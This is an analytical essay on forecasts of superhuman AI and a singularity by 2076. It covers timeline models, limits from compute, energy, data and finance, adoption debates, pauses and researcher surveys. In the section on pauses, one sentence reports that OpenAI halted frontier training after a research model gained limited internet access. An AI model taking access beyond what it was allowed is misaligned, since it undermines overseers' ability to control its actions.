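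| Median date for the automated coder | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the April update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | — |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | — |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives four main reasons for the April change. The authors switched to METR's larger set of tasks and added three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They also shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Finally, Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. New data explains much of the shift, but a substantial part came from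 a revised impression of what the data meant.

The main change in August was in method. Alongside the forecast based on coding uplift, the forecasters added one based on the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they extended that relationship to the revenue they expected when an automated coder arrives. Kokotajlo was struck that uplift, revenue and time horizons all gave him nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident.

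The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all three methods feed into the same model of future computing power and research, so an error there affects every date. The authors also chose many of the settings themselves. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that they may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his numbers for it.

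Since August, the model has also included the time needed to train a new system before its improvements can help with research, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Another August change clarified that all the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down.

### The November forecast

Lifland and colleagues inferred from figures in METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of this happening by then. The group responded with several new estimates of when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

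| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027, depending on how the method treats uncertain parameters |
| Extend labour uplift reported by staff exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
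| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027, if software alone can sustain an explosion |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

The first method assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. The second and third also leave out any extra speed from future automation, so their dates may be too late if the feedback loop strengthens. On the other hand, staff may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The fourth method gives two dates because it is unclear how much AI had already automated a year ago. If staff reports of uplift are accurate, the date is December 2027, but if AI did almost no useful automation a year ago and all the acceleration has come since, growth is steeper and the date becomes July. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only explosion is possible.

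The last method keeps the old model but discards the runs that don't match METR's finding. The remaining runs give a median only three months after the forecast, partly because in most of them the AI already has the research taste of a median human researcher. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the dates moved later, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than the rise in most of the runs that passed the first test.

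Filtering is reasonable if the model's structure is right and only its settings were off. But when fewer than one run in 25 matches the observation, the structure may be wrong. In the few runs that survive, automation tends to have unusually strong effects, which then continue into the forecast. If the acceleration came partly from something the model leaves out, such as a change in training methods, filtering would project a temporary gain as if it were lasting. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

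They finally judged that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their individual probabilities for TED-AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028.

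### Objections to the November dates

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, critiques the model's accounting of inputs, starting with computing power for experiments. METR's assessment had left open whether this computing power grew faster than before. Tadepalli calculates that doubling it relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast with no additional help from AI. He thinks such an increase is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more computers. AI would then still be an indirect cause, but the company could not keep raising its computing power above trend indefinitely.

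Tadepalli also tests the uplift figures by asking what a company would give up to keep its AI. Under the model he uses, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth as much as having about 49 times as many researchers. A company with that uplift should rather lose 98% of its researchers than its AI, which he finds implausible. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of their headcount to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same arithmetic, that implies an uplift of only about 1.3.

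The comparison probably understates the uplift, since GPT-5.2 was already a capable assistant and the question measures only the gain from newer models. Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher. Still, researchers in his test must name a price, which should discourage the casual exaggeration that an emoji poll allows. His test gives good reason to doubt the dates that depend on staff reports of tenfold gains.

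His most important objection concerns the step from SAR to TED-AI. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further stage of the same progress, but AI may have to wait for data to learn skills outside AI research. METR studied only AI research, so its findings are not evidence that this step is short, and anyone who already expected before November that progress would stall there has no reason to change their mind. The model also relies on a very rough conversion for this step. The 35% to 65% for TED-AI is therefore much less secure than the forecast for SAR.

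### The late end of the distributions

The same forecasters are much less certain about the long run than their medians suggest. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive only after October 2070, even if development went as fast as possible. The equivalent date was January 2050 for Halstead and April 2030 for Kokotajlo. The automated coder comes well before a singularity, so Lifland's distribution implies a chance below about 91% of a singularity by 2076.

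These late dates depend heavily on judgement. In December 2025, Lifland's simulations gave a 90% chance of an automated coder by 2062, but he moved the date to 2085 by hand to allow for mistakes and for obstacles the model left out, such as a shortage of data. In August, Halstead similarly lowered the estimates given by his version of the model, from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, because he found them too confident. Earlier experience supports such corrections, since Lifland's intuition that the AI 2027 model was too fast proved more accurate than the model.

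The AI Futures Project runs its simulations into the 2050s and beyond, but it says it would never confidently extend METR's trend for thirty years. A simulation can show what follows if today's feedback loop continues. Forecasters have to estimate the chance that the loop stops for decades from outside the model, and for the fifty-year question that chance matters more than whether the median falls in 2027 or 2032.

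## Physical limits, slow adoption and deliberate restraint

The simulations leave out most of what could halt AI progress for decades. AI companies could run short of chips, power, data or money. Other businesses might adopt AI too slowly to fund its development, current methods might lack something essential, and governments might order development to stop. Any of these could make a forecast for 2030 wrong, but a delay of five or ten years would still leave most of the fifty-year window.

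### Growth that cannot last

Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Much of that growth came from spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a collection of recent findings, puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president testified that the company expected to spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before, according to Epoch AI.

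The leading AI companies' computing power has been growing faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they could expand by taking a larger share. But if their total grows fourfold a year while the world's total grows 2.5-fold, a 25% share becomes 100% in about three years, after which they could grow only as fast as the chip supply.

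Budgets are limited too. Anthropic and OpenAI together spend around $90 billion a year on computing. If that sum tripled every year, in about six and a half years it would exceed the output of the world economy, now roughly $120 trillion. Unless AI has made the economy far larger by then, the present growth in spending has to end by the early 2030s.

### Power, chips, data and money

Shortages may slow AI progress sooner. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres' annual electricity use will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030, or about 3% of world demand. The agency's November 2026 outlook raised the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

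Three per cent of the world's electricity is not much, but data centres need it in a few places and within a few years. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), a Chinese report on the same outlook, points out that fewer than a hundred large AI projects would together draw 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand. Some developers plan to generate their own power from gas, but they would have to build 30% to 70% more capacity than they need to keep the supply reliable, and orders for gas turbines had already jumped by 70% in 2025. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips require will probably stay scarce until at least the end of 2027. The IEA thinks these bottlenecks make the fastest growth before 2030 less likely, but that demand could be higher afterwards, once investment has relieved them.

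The largest training runs of 2030 will probably draw 4 to 16 gigawatts of power each, according to a white paper by Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. Chips are becoming about 40% more energy-efficient each year, but Epoch AI's *AI energy use* found that the power needed to train leading models was still doubling annually as of 2025.

Larger projects take longer to build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a company must wait for computing power at different levels of investment.

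| Investment in computing | What the company must do | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | 2 years |
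| $300 billion | Have a new cutting-edge chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase adds about a year, so investors who want to see returns from one stage before paying for the next must wait longer each time. OpenAI's stock of computing power was then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, which would have produced a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI calculated that longer waits would delay it to about 2035. The slowdown had not reached the leading companies by late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both increasing their spending at least threefold a year. A five-year delay matters much less to whether the singularity arrives by 2076 than to a forecast with a median of 2029.

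Data may run short as well. In 2024 Epoch AI examined four possible limits on training: power, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delay from computations that must run one after another). It concluded that runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about two hundred times the probable size of the largest runs of 2026, would be feasible by 2030. However, a commenter in the online discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* thinks there may already be too little text for the computing power of 2026. Companies can partly replace human text with images, video, material written by AI, and practice on problems that a program can mark. These substitutes work best in mathematics and programming, so a shortage of data would hold back other skills more.

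Money is probably the nearest limit. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations has grown by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. Analysts' forecasts of AI investment for the year rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow*. If spending and operating cash both started at $730 billion and kept growing at these rates, the companies would invest about $6 trillion in 2030 but generate only about $1.7 trillion in cash. They would have to borrow the rest or raise it from shareholders. All five are still profitable, and AI might earn enough to change the trend, but at this point the pace of construction starts to depend on what lenders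 believe about AI.

### Progress on a flat budget

When budgets stop multiplying, computation can still grow because chips get cheaper, and algorithms can still improve. The table below shows how much this matters. It starts from the growth rates in Crox's review, with training computation growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. It also uses Cotra's assumption that the price of computation halves every two and a half years, and her original, slower rate of improvement for algorithms, 1.3-fold a year.

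| Scenario | Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to match one year at the present pace | Years of present-pace growth in fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | About 11-fold | 1 year | 50 |
| Budgets grow 23% a year, algorithms as now | 4.9-fold | 1.5 years | 33 |
| Flat budgets, algorithms as now | 4-fold | 1.7 years | 29 |
| Flat budgets, slow algorithms | 1.7-fold | 4.4 years | 11 |
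| No growth in computation, slow algorithms | 1.3-fold | 9 years | 5 to 6 |

Optimists reply to the shortage of computing power with the third row, in which most progress comes from better algorithms. That row is probably too hopeful unless AI takes over much of the research, because the hardware slowdown that Epoch AI expects would make new algorithms harder to find. The fourth row allows for this, and in it advances that now take one year would take more than four.

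Even so, fifty years at that rate would multiply effective compute by nearly 10¹². The growth in the last row, a factor of about 500,000, would still be enough for four of Cotra's six anchors and is just within the lowest ceiling on software efficiency that Forethought considered. Limits on inputs could therefore easily move a forecast from 2030 to 2045. They could prevent a singularity before 2076 only if it requires vastly more computation than most estimates suggest, or if algorithms also almost stop improving.

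### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish inventing a method, such as the large language model, from applying it in products, and both from diffusion, in which people adopt the products and organisations restructure around them. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but application and diffusion have their own speed limits.

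Reliability often limits applications of AI. A self-driving car that works almost all the time is not yet reliable enough to sell, and its developers can learn about the rare failures only by driving many miles, no faster than safety allows. In hospitals, mistakes are harmful enough to require long testing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outsiders checked it in practice.

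Diffusion is slower still, because organisations have to change. The first factory owners to buy electric motors gained little because they kept a layout built around a single steam engine. The large gains came after owners redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that counts of people who have tried chatbots exaggerate AI adoption. Around 40% of American adults had used generative AI by late 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

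Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier inventions, often before their employers had approved them. Use has continued to grow, and the IEA notes that the main providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier. The argument is convincing for software that anyone can open in a browser, but hospitals and electricity grid operators still can't change their procedures that way.

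For a singularity, the adoption of AI in AI research matters more than its adoption across the economy, because research is where AI would improve itself. An AI company can use its own model for research without permission from institutions such as hospitals. Its staff are enthusiastic and already work on computers, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. Slow adoption across the economy is therefore only weak evidence against the rapid arrival of superhuman AI.

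Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the second. They think "superintelligence" is too vague to be useful, and that some tasks leave little room to improve on human ability. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting political events, because much of the error comes from chance. This is plausible for elections but much less so for mathematics or chip design, where one better idea can be worth more than many ordinary ones. A singularity also doesn't require AI to foresee everything. In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined members of the AI Futures Project in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both groups agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until a much stronger form of AGI exists, and that such an AGI, if it came soon, would not be a normal technology. They still disagree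 mainly about whether it will come soon.

Slow adoption could delay superhuman AI indirectly, though. If hospitals, banks and factories take decades to get much value from AI, they won't pay enough to support trillion-dollar data centres. Investors would then stop increasing their spending at an earlier row of Epoch AI's table of waiting times, leading to the flat budgets already considered. This is a stronger reason to doubt early dates than any difficulty in using AI for research.

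Slow adoption might also limit how much technical change speeds up, which is the last part of the definition. A superhuman AI could propose thousands of drugs, but each clinical trial would still take years. Tests are shorter in mathematics, software and much of engineering design, however, and even a forty-year delay like electrification's, counted from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, would end in 2062, within the fifty-year window.

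### Missing ideas

Some researchers believe that no amount of computation will turn present systems into general intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. In a 2022 position paper, he proposed systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions in an abstract form rather than predict text. He left Meta in late 2025 to found a company for this research. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks remain unreliable outside the range of their training and should be combined with programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, stresses that language models don't keep learning from experience as people do.

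LeCun has also made an argument precise enough to test. A language model produces text one piece at a time, and he reasoned that if each piece has a chance e of leading the answer off course, an answer of n pieces has a (1 − e)ⁿ chance of being correct. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 pieces has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 pieces has almost none. This version of the objection has failed. By late 2026, models were finishing programming tasks that take people a working week, which involves far longer chains of text. The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired, but a model that runs its code, gets an error and tries again can repair many of them.

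The strongest evidence that current methods can produce new ideas comes from mathematics. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* in the newsletter Understanding AI. Claude could not have copied the proof from its training data, because no proof existed. Marcus could reasonably reply that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a neural network was working with the kind of symbolic program he recommended. But Claude could use that program without a new theory of intelligence, and a limitation that companies can remove by giving a model a tool is not much of an obstacle over fifty years.

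Other versions of the objection have not been refuted. Mathematics involves neither the physical world nor unclear goals, and models still fall short on work that is hard to check, including ordinary office work. One likely reason, given by Sutton, is that a model's training is largely complete when a company starts using it, while a new employee learns from corrections over several months. Developers have partly made up for this with long inputs, written notes and repeated retraining, but nobody yet knows whether these methods will be enough.

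Suppose AGI needs several more breakthroughs. Since 2012, researchers have made a major change of method roughly every five years: deep networks for images in 2012, the transformer (the design behind language models) in 2017, and reasoning models in 2024. If new ones arrive at random at that average rate, the chance of at least five by 2076 is about 97%, and the chance of at least ten is 54%. This estimate is crude, since a missing idea could be much harder to find than those three. Still, ruling out AGI for fifty years would require that it need many more than ten breakthroughs, or that they arrive much more slowly. Even LeCun wrote in 2024 that human-level AI would take several years, if not a decade.

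### Pauses and pacing

People could also decide to slow down. OpenAI has paused some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, as Axios reported that month. According to its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The pauses show that a leading company will accept some delay for safety, but they lasted less than four weeks in total and involved only one company.

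Governments could impose longer delays. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the American government, starting with a mandatory temporary pause on making the most advanced models more capable, including models that companies use only internally. Under this plan, the government would begin with the simplest measure and move towards measures that are more effective but harder to carry out. The group thinks officials could require the pause today with very little preparation.

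How much a pause delays AI depends on what it covers. Lorica reports that Anthropic has two objections to limiting only pretraining. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and they could use the time to find better ways to train. When the limit ended, they might quickly make up much of the delay. A two-year pause on large training runs could therefore delay a singularity by less than two years, while one that also stopped research would delay it by about two years.

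A ban lasting past 2076 faces the same difficulty on a larger scale. Inspectors can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but developers need smaller data centres as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a result that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. With gains of 30% a year, the same thousandfold reduction takes 26 years. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can already train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP on rented chips for tens of millions of dollars. A lasting ban would therefore also have to restrict research or chip ownership in every country able to take the lead.

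Deliberate restraint would be hard but not impossible. Most of the machines for making advanced chips come from one Dutch company, ASML, so a few governments acting together could control the supply. A frightening accident might also create political will that doesn't exist now. Countries have kept up other restrictions for decades, such as the ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though none of those required them to give up anything as profitable as AI.

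Chip export controls are a different kind of restraint because they are meant to slow one country. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that supply much computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. China was already well behind in computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2, by Epoch AI's estimate. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months, which puts Horinger about 27 months behind. Controls like these barely slow the leading companies. They may make an American pause easier to accept, since a rival two years behind is less of a reason to hurry.

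### War and financial collapse

In 2026, war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, causing what the IEA called the largest energy shock in history. The agency's main scenarios still changed little from the year before, according to a Carbon Brief summary of its outlook (Evans, 2026). Investment in AI kept growing through the crisis, although fighting has made data centres a target.

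A war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, would do far more damage. Epoch AI estimates that a new cutting-edge factory takes four to five years to build, so recovery might take at least that long. Rebuilding many factories at once, without Taiwan's engineers and suppliers, could easily take a decade. The world would still have the chips already in data centres, and researchers could keep improving algorithms.

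A financial crash would probably matter less. The commenter who worries about data expects leading models in 2031 to use 200 to 400 times as much computation as current ones, and thinks a burst bubble might cut that to a third. With computation growing 2.5-fold a year, that would be a delay of about 14 months. A long depression that also ended research budgets would cause a longer delay, but few depressions have lasted more than a decade. To keep a singularity from happening by 2076, a disaster would have to destroy advanced industry across most of the world and keep it from recovering for a generation or more, as a large nuclear war might.

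### What forecasts leave out

Forecasters usually set these possibilities aside. Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with "absent defeaters", and Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Researchers who run the large surveys ask respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. These assumptions are sensible for studying the technology, but they make the published probabilities too high as forecasts of what will happen, by an amount nobody has measured.

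Over fifty years, the correction depends more on how long a disruption lasts than on how likely it is. A short pause barely matters, but a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a ban or catastrophe that lasts past 2076 must reduce her probability of a singularity by a tenth. A lasting disruption can prevent the singularity only if it comes first. If such a disruption has a 0.2% chance of starting in any year, the chance that it comes first is 2% if AI would otherwise bring about a singularity in ten years, and almost 10% if it would take fifty.

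## Surveys of AI researchers

Some estimates come from asking AI researchers when they expect machines to match or outdo humans, rather than from modelling AI progress. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list by the research group AI Impacts, last updated in January 2024, covers 20 such surveys. Most put the date by which this is 50% likely between the 2030s and the 2070s, but one change in the wording of the question moves that date into the next century.

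### Fifty years of asking

In 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists when a computer would show the intelligence of an adult human. Fewer than a third expected it by 1992, almost a third chose 2022, and the rest thought it would take longer. AI Impacts points out that the median estimate of 50 years was longer than in recent surveys, although early AI researchers have a reputation for optimism.

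The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups in 2012 and 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on AGI, members of the Greek association for AI, and a hundred leading AI researchers. They set a fairly low bar in the questionnaire, which is printed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*. A machine had to be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

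People who go to a conference on AGI probably expect it sooner than most researchers do. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues avoided this problem by inviting everyone who had recently published at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. They also asked about a stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to do every task more cheaply than people.

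In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same conferences (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). They changed the wording of many questions but got nearly the same date. They also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016, whose forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and again in October 2023, when it invited authors from six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition as the largest survey of AI researchers to date.

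| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Unknown | — | 2022 (a prediction without a probability) | — |
| Müller and Bostrom, philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Müller and Bostrom, AGI conference | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller and Bostrom, Greek association | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
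| Müller and Bostrom, leading researchers | 29 | 29% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2025 | 2061 | — |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2039 | 2060 | 2119 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The even-chance date stayed near 2060 from 2016 to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a little over a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying researchers from more conferences doesn't seem to explain the change, because those from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

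AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The 2023 survey is larger and its raw answers are public, so it shows particularly well how the probability estimated for a fifty-year period depends on the question and the method.

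### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts asked some respondents when they expected HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, and others when they expected full automation of labour, which is defined in terms of occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so a world with HLMI should already have full automation, or be very close to it. But the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation a 50% chance only by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. Even the dates for a 10% chance were ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037.

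Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions drew different answers, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation first had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious.

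Some respondents may also have imagined machines in actual use, although the instructions explicitly told them to consider only what would be feasible. Even Sarma and colleagues, who review forecasts professionally, mistakenly describe the full-automation date as requiring economic deployment.

Respondents most often expected jobs in computing and mathematics to last longest, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77 and health care with 56. If the 2116 date depends partly on the belief that such work would be the hardest to automate, it deserves less weight after AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics.

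### From many answers to one curve

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To turn three points into a full forecast, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each person's answers. In this distribution, the probability that the event happens t years from now is proportional to

t^(k − 1) × e^(−t/θ).

Here k sets the shape of the curve and θ stretches it over time. A computer chooses the values that bring the curve closest to the three points. AI Impacts then takes the mean of all respondents' probabilities for each future year. The date given for HLMI, 2047, is the year when this mean reaches 50%.

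In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) rewrote this analysis and examined each step. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two points exactly but usually not three. One respondent gave the event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points. This hardly changed the overall forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

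The choice of average matters more. When respondents estimate the probability of full automation by 2080 or 2100, their estimates cluster near 0% and near 100%. The average falls between the two clusters, where few estimates lie. Because respondents who think full automation is nearly impossible keep the average down for centuries, it doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski uses the median, the probability that half the respondents exceed, instead of the average. The median starts below the average and later overtakes it, so it concentrates the forecast in a narrower range of years. He chose it mainly for convenience and says he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

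Some statisticians would prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean gives 3.2%. If the second person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary average falls only to about 5%, but the geometric mean gives 1%. This method doesn't work on these data because many of the fitted curves reach 0% or 100%, and a single such value overrides all the others.

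Adamczewski also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question. The pooled median gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He did this partly because readers mostly hear about the earlier date. Of the seven academic articles he found citing either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

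### Asking for years or for probabilities

AI Impacts also asked each timing question in two ways. Half the respondents named the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Respondents who named years gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who gave probabilities.

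The table below gives the median raw answers from Adamczewski's analysis, converted into dates. They differ slightly from the fitted curves.

| | People who named years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 10% by 2028, 50% by 2043, 90% by 2073 | 10% by 2033, 30% by 2043, 50% by 2063 |
| Full automation of labour | 10% by 2063, 50% by 2093, 90% by 2123 | 0% by 2033, 2% by 2043, 10% by 2073 |

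The median respondent who named years for HLMI gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2073, while the median respondent who gave probabilities for full automation put the chance of that by the same year at 10%. Both groups came from the same pool of researchers, and the two milestones should arrive at almost the same time.

Nobody knows which form of the question produces more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts gives both equal weight. One possible reason the answers differ is that asking for the year when the chance reaches 90% implies that there is such a year. A respondent who doubts this has to write in "never", but can enter a low number when asked for probabilities.

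The earlier surveys mistakenly offered 40 years instead of 50 as the longest period for HLMI, and AI Impacts kept that period so that the results would stay comparable. The respondents who gave probabilities for HLMI therefore never gave one for the next fifty years.

The economist Robin Hanson got much later dates by asking about past progress. Around 2012 he asked roughly ten AI experts how far their subfields had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years. About half of the answers were between 5% and 10%. At that pace, reaching human ability would take 200 years or more in total. The 2016 survey included similar questions, and a first look at the answers didn't suggest such long waits, but nobody has analysed them carefully.

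### The chance by 2076

The published curves give the following rough probabilities for the end of 2076, by interpolation between the nearest points.

| Curve | Published points | Chance by the end of 2076 |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average of respondents | 50% by 2047, 80% by 2110 | About 67% |
| Full automation, average of respondents | 20% by 2051, 50% by 2116 | About 35% |
| Both milestones pooled, median | 50% by 2073, 80% by 2103 | About 53% |

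The same survey gives odds of two to one in favour or almost two to one against, depending on whether researchers were asked about tasks or occupations. HLMI had not arrived by late 2026, but removing the roughly 9% probability that the curve gave to the years up to then only lowers the first figure to about 64%.

Respondents disagree widely, so none of these numbers represents a consensus. When they estimated the chance of HLMI within 40 years, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 10% to 95%. They seem not to realise how much they differ, since only 10% thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical AI researcher about the date. A larger sample would measure the average more precisely but wouldn't reduce the disagreement.

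Both milestones include physical work, which the singularity may not require, so its probability could be higher than these figures. But the singularity also requires much faster technical change, which could make it less likely.

### Who answered and what they know

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts emailed 20,066 authors, of whom 18,459 had working addresses. It offered each $50, after a pilot study compared paid and unpaid invitations. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about it.

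A response rate of 15% is normal for such a large mailing, but it leaves a lot of room for error. If the researchers who didn't answer would have given HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2076, rather than the 67% given by those who did, the average for everyone contacted would be about 53%.

There is little sign of a difference that large. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average author, but neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts. Respondents with a first degree from Asia did expect HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. But these checks compare only people who answered, so they could miss a difference between respondents and non-respondents in how interested they were in the future of AI.

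Even a perfectly representative sample of AI researchers might forecast badly. Training neural networks and predicting the course of a technology are different skills, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no special forecasting ability among their respondents. They also cite research in which experts made poor predictions about their own subjects. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate if the errors cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors caused by the wording of a question, because they shift everyone's answers in the same direction.

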